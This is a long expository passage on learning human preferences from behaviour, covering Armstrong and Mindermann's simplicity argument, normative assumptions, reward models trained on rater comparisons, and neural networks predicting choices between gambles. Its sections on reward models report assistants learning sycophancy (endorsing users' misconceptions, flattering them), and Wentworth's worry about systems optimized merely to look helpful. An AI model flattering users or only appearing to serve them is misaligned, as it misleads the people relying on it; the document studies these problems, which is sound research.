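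Suppose the shortest program for Alice's complete policy is a million bits long. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the pair into a program for her policy. The three degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than this minimum. A programmer can make the indifferent pair by adding an instruction to ignore the reward to the million bits. To make the greedy pair, she instead adds a rule that gives 1 point when an action matches the policy, and a planner that picks the action with the most points.

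If a planner p and a reward function R fit Alice's behaviour, a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p will also produce that behaviour from −R. This reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity gives no good reason to choose Alice's actual reward function over its exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct pair could be written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair could be extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as flipping a sign take little code. Their results also don't show which of the nearby pairs is shortest. Even a small difference in length could matter, because under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But then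 the conclusion about what Alice wants would depend on a detail of the language, such as whether finding a maximum takes less code than finding a minimum.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

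Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answers. They reason that the reasonable pair must specify how strong every bias is. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing a high but irrelevant number (anchoring), and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

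The argument from the strength of biases is weaker than it looks, because it shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but Alice's policy is complicated too. If her brain works through something like preferences and a planner, the shortest program for her policy might contain the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

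They have a better argument, which is that people disagree about how to explain the same behaviour. They cite Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, which they also cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate expected utility theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people split the same behaviour into preferences and errors in different ways, at most one of their answers can be the shortest.

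### How badly a system could do

The *regret* of a policy is how much value it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from work by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy π that the system follows (this is now the system's policy, not Alice's),

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the system does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the maximum. Suppose it chooses between two lunches for Alice, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, when she gets a lunch worth −1 and could have had one worth 1. If the system always serves salad, its regret is 2 when salad is worth −1 and the other lunch is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half the maximum.

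The bound describes only the worst case and assumes that every reward function in the allowed range is still possible, however strange. It does not apply once a designer can rule out some rewards, such as those under which Alice wants to be ill, but behaviour alone cannot rule them out.

### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these premises *normative assumptions* and want AI systems to use a minimal set of them, then infer the rest from data.

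One candidate premise, which Armstrong discusses in the post *Normative assumptions*, is that people's stated regret is accurate. Suppose Alice often says on the morning after a doughnut that she should have had the salad, but never says she regrets a salad. If she is right, the greedy pair is wrong because it makes the doughnut her best choice at the counter. The indifferent pair is wrong because it gives her nothing to regret, and the reversed discounter is wrong because it makes the doughnut the better lunch. The anti-greedy pair is wrong because it implies that she should regret the salads too. The premise rules out every pair in the table except the hyperbolic discounter, though it would not settle the exact value of k.

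However, people lie, deceive themselves and say what others expect. A designer could train a system to recognize unreliable statements, but Armstrong points out that the labels for this training would come from people too. Whoever decides which of Alice's regrets are sincere makes another normative assumption.

Armstrong also uses anchoring to show how people distinguish a bias from a preference. In the usual experiment, participants sit in a calm room, see a random number and then offer more if the number was high. He imagines a second version in which the seller first insults or compliments them, and a third in which the exchange is broadcast to the world. If their offers changed by the same amount in all three, he would call the first change a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second in between. In his view, people think of themselves as having a few deep motives, such as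 pride or shame, and a random number is unrelated to any of them.

One commenter on his post extends this to money pumps, sequences of trades in which a person with inconsistent preferences keeps paying to end up where she started. People normally treat these as proof of irrationality, but someone who enjoyed making the trades would be buying entertainment. An observer who calls the trades a mistake has to assume that people don't enjoy making them.

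Information about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but calling fits both. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to want the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence makes her think he is likely to win, she seems to want him to win. A model of the decision process can therefore contain evidence about preferences that the policy does not. But an observer still has to know what the parts of the process mean, which is easy in a labelled program and much harder in a brain.

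### Christiano's easy version of the problem

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

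If the goal is to match a human expert, he argues, a more accurate model of the person is better. But a perfect model of Alice at the counter would choose the doughnut just as she does. To choose better, a system has to know which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to treat as errors, so its model of her errors determines everything it does differently from her. Predictive accuracy cannot be the standard for training that error model, because it does not distinguish the good parts of a decision from the bad ones.

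Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, and expects a full account of human error to be about as hard to write down as a full model of human behaviour. This is a judgement about difficulty, not a proof like Armstrong and Mindermann's. He also suspects that cognitive science may show that the question was not well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports that suspicion by questioning whether a reward function can represent human values at all, since people construct some preferences as they go and hold some values that cannot be measured on a single scale.

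### Whether a good predictor learns values anyway

The most optimistic reply, which John Wentworth gives in *Alignment By Default* (2020), is that a system trained only to predict will learn what people value as a by-product. He agrees that predictive power alone is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict their behaviour perfectly and would contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know how to find them.

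Wentworth points out that the same is true of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest has no separate part for "tree", yet neural networks trained to predict develop one, often a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity across a few. He explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no difference a mile away, but knowing that the object is a tree helps you predict what other trees are like. A network with limited capacity has to use such summaries. Wentworth expected human values to be among them, and gave a probability of about 70 percent that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of those values. He has since narrowed the claim to the things people care about, and is agnostic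 about whether the values themselves are a natural abstraction.

Wentworth's prediction about what networks will in fact learn does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which is about what follows from behaviour and simplicity. But his comparison with trees may not apply to preferences. A network that classifies a bush as a tree will make bad predictions about it, but one that treats Alice's weakness as a preference may predict her equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives a related reason for doubt. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how people predict something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Armstrong argues that attributing preferences to someone in order to satisfy them is a different task, so being good at prediction does not guarantee being good at that task.

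Wentworth also doubted the next step, in which training makes a system act on the concept it has learned. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the concept exists, and the whole path about a 10 percent chance. He thought the most likely failure was a system optimized to look as if it does what people want.

*The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty that would remain even if people had no biases. People value things as they understand them, and their understanding can be wrong. If a woman wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear how a system should help her. It can't just convince her that the ghosts are happy, because she wants them to actually be happy. A system also usually sees only her choices, so it cannot learn how much she cares about things that her choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet. In *Machine Theory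 of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls a similar difficulty the value generalization problem, because a system has to predict most of what people care about from the small part that their actions reveal.

### What text adds

Language models learn from text in which people often call their own actions mistakes, but the theorem still applies because writing is also behaviour. The greedy pair can give Alice 1 point for eating the doughnut and another for writing the next day that she regrets it. A system can treat her regret as evidence about her preferences only if it assumes that people usually mean what they write.

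But text also shows how people use words such as "temptation", "careless" and "what she really wanted", and when they accept or reject each other's excuses. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn something about the normative assumptions that people share. It learns them as facts about how people judge one another, so it can predict that most readers would call the doughnut a lapse without treating it as one in its own decisions. If the model has already learned a theory of human error and the designer can find it, nobody has to write one out.

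The designer still has to choose which learned concept to use as Alice's values. A model trained on enough text might predict what she says at the counter ("I've earned this"), what she says the next morning, what her doctor would advise and what most people would call a mistake. These predictions can all be accurate and still support different choices of lunch. Her own answers may also be unstable, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their values differently when the order of the questions changes. Armstrong's research programme leaves most of the inference to the AI system but leaves this choice to people, who have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

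Developers could instead let further training select the concept, for example by having Alice rate lunch suggestions while she stands at the counter. Her ratings would fit "what Alice wants" fairly well, but they would fit "what Alice approves of when she is hungry" better. *Alignment By Default* argues that such training could still work if the ratings were good enough to point towards her values, but noisy enough that the system gained nothing from modelling how she produces them. Wentworth warns that the range of ratings that meet both conditions is narrow and may not exist.

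## What a reward model learns about the people who rate answers

Companies that build chat assistants usually ask crowd-workers or ordinary users to compare two answers to the same question and pick one. Developers then train a reward model (some researchers call it a preference model) on these choices, and from then on use its scores in place of the raters' choices. Training finds whatever explains the choices, so developers face the same difficulty as someone who trains a lunch adviser on ratings that Alice gives at the counter.

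### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option case of noisy rationality. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it, an answer a with utility u(a) beats an answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

As with Alice's salad, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 percent chance of winning.

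The reward model estimates this utility for each answer. Developers train it to make the raters' actual choices likely, by minimizing a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the network gives a frank answer a score of 2 and a flattering one a score of 1. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the frank answer and 1.31 if she picks the flattering one. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the network gave the opposite choice. This probability is 0.27 if she picks the frank answer and 0.73 if she picks the flattering one, so choices to which the network gave a lower probability move the scores more. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as the network allows.

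The developer then uses the scores to select answers or train the assistant. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) describes a common version called GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. A penalty discourages large departures from an earlier version of the assistant. No rater takes part at this stage. The process favors whatever raises the score, even in answers unlike any that a rater has seen.

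### One number for values and mistakes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function that returns a single real number for a question and an answer. Suppose Alice compares two answers to a medical question. One is accurate but hedged, and is worth 2 to her. The other is wrong but confident, and is worth only 1, but its tone adds 1.5 to its appeal, an influence she would reject if she noticed it. She therefore chooses the confident answer 62 percent of the time, and a reward model that fits her choices scores it 0.5 higher than the accurate one.

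The reward model would give the same scores if Alice really valued a confident tone at 1.5. Both explanations have the same loss, so training does not favour either. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Separating her values from her mistakes would require two quantities, but the reward model returns only their sum. The score therefore belongs to the second grade of detail, preferences plus random error.

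The network's internal activity may contain more information. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes an attempt to read it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The researchers then classified the features as positive or negative by whether they aligned with human preferences, so a feature that raters reward by mistake would count as positive.

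### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model usually learns from many raters without information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the model.

Suppose a flattering answer is worth 1 unit more than a frank one to 60 percent of raters, and 5 units less to the other 40 percent. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the flattering answer wins 60 percent of comparisons, and the fitted score favours it by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But its average benefit relative to the frank answer is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so raters would on average be better off with the frank answer. The data don't show that the minority has the stronger preference, because a rater who prefers the frank answer by 5 units makes the same choice as one who prefers it by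 1.

Random errors would restore some of this information. If the same raters are noisily rational with β = 1, the mild majority picks flattery only 73 percent of the time, while the minority almost never does. Flattery then wins 44 percent of comparisons and scores about 0.24 lower than frankness. If raters make fewer errors, with β above about 1.6, flattery scores higher again. The answer the assistant learns to give therefore depends partly on how consistently people choose, even if what they want stays the same.

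Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is essentially the average probability that it beats another answer, assuming that raters see all pairs equally often. Adding another answer can therefore change the order of the existing answers. Suppose developers add a vague answer to the flattering and frank ones. The majority ranks the flattering answer first, the frank one second and the vague one last, while the minority ranks the frank answer first, the vague one second and the flattering one last. Everyone again chooses without error.

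| Answer | Wins against flattering | Wins against frank | Wins against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frank | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The frank answer now scores highest, about 0.31 above the flattering one, although nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers the flattering one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. Here the failure happens to favour the answer with the higher average benefit, but a different third answer could have favoured the flattering one.

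Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who depend on the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, so a better algorithm would not fully solve the problem.

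The paper also treats irrationality as hidden context. A lapse of attention appears in the same place in its equations as a rater's identity, so a reward model cannot tell whether a rating reflects a careless moment or a different rater with other values. Such errors don't distort the ranking of answers if they are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild condition on its shape). Mistakes by tired raters would roughly meet these conditions if they were equally common for all kinds of answers. A bias towards confident or flattering answers does not meet them, because it raises only those answers' scores.

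As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a distribution of possible scores. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested how often the models scored a harmful answer to a trick prompt above a safe one. A standard reward model did so for 25.1 percent of the prompts, and a distributional model for 13.4 percent when the researchers compared answers by the low end of their score distributions. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. A wide distribution shows that raters' choices conflict, but it cannot show whether raters want different things or some of them made mistakes.

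### Length, formatting and confidence

Researchers have also studied which qualities of an answer raters and reward models favour. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair from seven preference datasets. They had a language model describe each resulting feature in words, then estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

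| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | Optimistic, without criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
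| Reddit (votes on comments) | Definitive and unqualified | +8 |
| PRISM (international crowd-workers) | Asserts definite opinions rather than neutrality | −8 |

On average, about four features were active for each pair, and these recovered 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over chance. Much of what a reward model learns from such data therefore amounts to a short list of likes and dislikes. The listed features correlate with the raters' choices but may not have caused them.

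The list can also be misread as a record of the raters' values. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that raters who marked down mentions of sustainability were probably rejecting remarks that had nothing to do with the question. Three-quarters of these raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, which makes a dislike of environmentalism a less likely explanation. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in questions where it matters. Similarly, the raters in HH-RLHF who penalized uncertainty may reasonably have wanted an answer when there was one, but a model could learn from them never to admit doubt.

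It is hard to say whether a preference for long answers is a mistake. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers. The survey asked about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but not about length, formatting or the language of refusals. Those features were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as simple text measures of the qualities the survey did ask about.

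The participants' stated priorities were still related to their ratings. People who cared more about a quality favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong in it, and those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight. Long answers may seem more informative because they often are. Favouring confident answers is more clearly a bias, because it leads raters who want facts to misjudge answers by their own standard. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues which found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

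Reward models also learn preferences that people do not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority verdict of three human judges on 100 pairs of answers. On average, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with the judges' choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for list formatting.

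The training data suggest how this happens. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time, and for list formatting the figure was 65.5 percent. The networks seem to have learned a rule from these weak tendencies in ordinary answers and applied it to exaggerated ones too. Part of the gap could come from differences between the human judges and the earlier raters. But if the networks did generalize this way, one cannot infer a bias in people directly from a bias in the reward model.

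### Agreement with the user

The best-studied of these features is sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human ratings encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

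No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so the score reflects both, and a false answer that agrees with the user can be preferred if agreement raises its score more than being false lowers it.

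Sharma and colleagues tested this trade-off with 266 common misconceptions, on the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher in 45 percent of cases. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these misconceptions and could not look anything up, so they probably erred because the false answers persuaded them, not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

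Optimizing for a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy in assistants. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

A more recent measurement suggests that raters favor agreement less strongly than the usual account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

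In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
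| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent reward for agreement in HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, may therefore be a reward for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. They vote on their own conversations, which may make agreement more welcome, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

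Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement because the claims are correct, and a model may still learn that agreement in general is good. A reward model could therefore favour flattery even if its raters never flattered anyone.

Developers can also introduce the problem without any raters. In some training, a language model scores answers against a written rubric, which may be little more than the name of a value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained to emphasize these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result shows that a rubric can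 modestly increase inappropriate agreement, but only when its values are chosen to do so.

### Adding psychology to the training method

A designer who knows how people judge could build that knowledge into training. Knox and colleagues (2022) ask what people compare when they watch two short clips of behaviour. People might compare the total reward in each clip, or they might compare each clip's regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this work as one alternative to the Bradley-Terry account of raters.

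Suppose a robot is bringing Alice her lunch. It gets a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for delivering the lunch. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards her desk, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who adds up rewards is indifferent. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. A rater who judges by regret therefore prefers the first clip. A reward model built on the wrong assumption that the rater adds up rewards can fit this choice only by giving steps towards the desk a higher reward than steps away from it, which represents the rater's judgement of good planning as a preference for that direction.

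*KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, brought prospect theory into the training of language models. KTO needs only single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, not pairs of answers. It measures an answer's gain or loss by how much training has changed the assistant's probability of giving it. If that probability has doubled compared with a reference copy of the assistant, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69, and if it has halved, the loss is 0.69. A curve like the one in prospect theory then converts gains and losses into subjective value, relative to a reference point. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero, the gain would count as 0.72 and the loss as −1.63.

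According to Liu and colleagues, Ethayarajh's group also proved that the other common training methods imply some curve of this kind, differing mainly in its shape and reference point. That makes it harder to credit KTO's results to its psychology. Unusually, the bias describes how people are supposed to value changes in an assistant's probabilities, and it has no term for why a rater marked an answer as she did. If she marks an answer as desirable because it flatters her, KTO makes flattery more likely.

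*Humanline* adds the other half of prospect theory, the distorted weighting of probabilities. Online training, which uses fresh answers from the current assistant, tends to work better than offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because fresh answers are closer to what people perceive the assistant as likely to say. They also prove that clipping, a standard way to stabilize training, is a special case of a sampling rule derived from prospect theory. Clipping limits the credit for making a word more likely. With a limit of 20 percent, raising a word's probability from 10 to 12 percent earns credit in that round, but raising it further earns no more.

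Liu and colleagues then made two changes to offline training. They refreshed the reference copy regularly and set different limits for increases and decreases. Before the changes, offline training had produced an assistant that beat GPT-4 Turbo in just over 15 percent of comparisons on instruction-following tasks, according to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*. The changes raised this to roughly 25 percent, about the same as online training. They caution that this works only with suitable data, which roughly means answers the original assistant was already fairly likely to give.

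This is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for the psychology behind it. Nobody measured how people perceive the probabilities of an assistant's answers. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort these probabilities in the same way as they do with money, because measuring the distortion over so many possible answers would be intractable. Their changes also helped with mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer and human perception doesn't affect the reward. More stable training might explain both results, and Chicago Booth calls prospect theory only one possible explanation.

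### Who decides what counts as a rater's mistake

None of these methods gives a reward model a way to detect a rater's mistakes. Unless someone adds further information, the model learns a consistent bias as if it were a value, and the assistant then learns to satisfy it. Developers can correct a bias once they have identified it. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, so they reversed the labels of 1,000 such comparisons. A reward model's accuracy on safety tests then rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, with no clear loss elsewhere. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse, which reduced how often the models disagreed with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

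Both corrections depend on a value judgment. Movva and colleagues assumed that the voters' preference for unsafe answers should not count, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treated the majority of their judges as right. Such assumptions are easy to accept when an answer is dangerous or padded with jargon, but harder to justify for the Chatbot Arena voters who favoured agreement on personal matters, since some of them may have wanted comfort more than correction. Asking people what they want does not always resolve this. Kirk's *Putting the H Back in RLHF* describes research in which the preferences people reveal when they use AI systems often conflict with the ones they state.

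A reward model may still contain some of the information required for such a correction. Sharma and colleagues tested the Claude 2 reward model, without retraining it, by adding a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same network then selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about the difference between a true answer and a pleasing one that its ordinary score did not fully reflect.

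## Networks trained on thousands of gambles

Researchers can train a network to predict which option people choose in a gamble, then check whether it has learned a known bias such as loss aversion, and how strongly. Errors in a reward model are harder to find, because nobody knows how much a confident tone influences the people who rate a chatbot's answers.

### The choices13k dataset

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, then the largest public dataset of risky choices. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. One gamble, for example, paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 or 48 with probability 0.1 each, and 50 with probability 0.2. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each answered 20 problems for $0.75 plus 10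 percent of their winnings from one problem. In 16 of the 20 problems, they also saw, after choosing, what the other gamble would have paid.

An average of 16 people answered each problem, and a model has to predict the proportion of choices that went to each gamble. Researchers score the model by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual proportions, usually multiplied by 100. On that scale, an error of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points, and an error of 4 to a miss of 20. No model can reach zero, because another 16 people would have chosen slightly differently.

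### Theories with learned parts

An unrestricted network can learn almost any relationship between gambles and choices, but it is hard to see what the network has learned. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues therefore built networks in the form of existing theories and trained them on 9,831 of the problems.

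The simplest theory is that people follow expected value, with random errors. The next is expected utility, which gives a gamble the value

V = Σ u(x) × p, summed over its possible payoffs

Here p is the probability of a payoff x, and u(x) is how much that payoff is worth to the person. Theorists usually propose a formula for u, such as u(x) = x^0.88. Peterson and colleagues instead had a small network learn the whole curve, and used the noisy-rational formula to turn values into choice probabilities. This tests every version of expected utility at once, because if even the best possible curve mispredicts people's choices, the problem is the form of the theory rather than the formula chosen for u.

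They then loosened the constraints on the network step by step. In the prospect theory version, the network also learns a weight for each probability. In the most general version, it receives all the numbers for both gambles and can combine them in any way. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted the gamble most people preferred.

| Form | What the network learns | Accuracy |
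|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A value for each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also a weight for each probability | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of a few simple curves to use for each problem | 84.15% |

Expected utility, with its single curve, already predicts most majority preferences, and removing every restriction improves accuracy by only 3.4 points. The differences are clearer in squared error, which also reflects how strongly people preferred one gamble. By that measure, the largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory with learned curves.

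How the theories ranked depended on the amount of data. The learned utility curve needed about a quarter of the data to beat the formulas theorists had proposed. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory predicted better than a simpler version, but with more data it did slightly worse. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers had too little data to support more complicated ones.

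### The mixture of theories

The context-dependent network predicts choices well but does little to explain them, so Peterson and colleagues looked for a simpler model that would predict them as well. Their *mixture of theories* has two learned utility curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that shows loss aversion. It also has two probability-weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that overweights small ones. Two further networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use.

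Suppose someone can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins or loses $100. On a utility curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically, the toss is worth 0, so she is indifferent. On a curve that counts losses double, it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so she would rather refuse. An equal mixture of the two curves gives −25. If the toss came with a different alternative, the mixture could change, and she would appear more or less loss averse. The sizes of the largest and smallest payoffs and the spread between payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used.

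When one gamble is *dominated*, meaning it is worse than the other in every respect, the model skips the calculation and predicts that a fixed, learned share of people will choose it.

This model predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted it to individual participants, its error was 5.8, compared with 6.3 for the best standard formula of prospect theory. This advantage is small. Both errors are much larger than those for group averages, partly because one person's choices vary more than an average does.

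*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern in strategic choices. It covers more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs for each combination. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only her own choice, but people often depart from it. A trained network captured systematic behaviour that existing models missed, and the researchers used it to develop an interpretable model that was almost as accurate.

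### Why small datasets favour built-in psychology

Before choices13k, neural networks were poor at predicting choices between gambles. A 2015 contest used 150 problems that 446 people had answered in laboratories in Israel. According to Bourgin and colleagues, an ordinary neural network given only the payoffs and probabilities had an error of 7.39 on the test problems, which means its predictions typically missed by 27 percentage points. A psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) had an error of 0.99.

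BEAST starts from the difference in expected value between the two gambles, then adds the effect of four tendencies and a random error. Consider again the choice between $5 for certain and a 1 percent chance of $500, which have the same expected value:

- People who imagine the worst outcome compare $5 with nothing and take the $5.
- People who treat all outcomes as equally likely compare $5 with $250 and take the gamble.
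- People who care only about whether they gain or lose take the $5, since it is a certain gain.
- People who want to avoid regret also take the $5, because it turns out better 99 times in 100.

Prospect theory models the appeal of long shots as a distortion of their probabilities. In BEAST, people's choices depend on how they imagine the possible outcomes.

Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to give a network a better starting point. They generated about 100,000 new problems and trained the network to reproduce BEAST's prediction for each. They then continued training it on the real choices, changing it only slightly at each step so that it would keep what it had learned from BEAST. Its error on the 2015 test problems fell to 0.53, which means its predictions were typically off by about 7 points.

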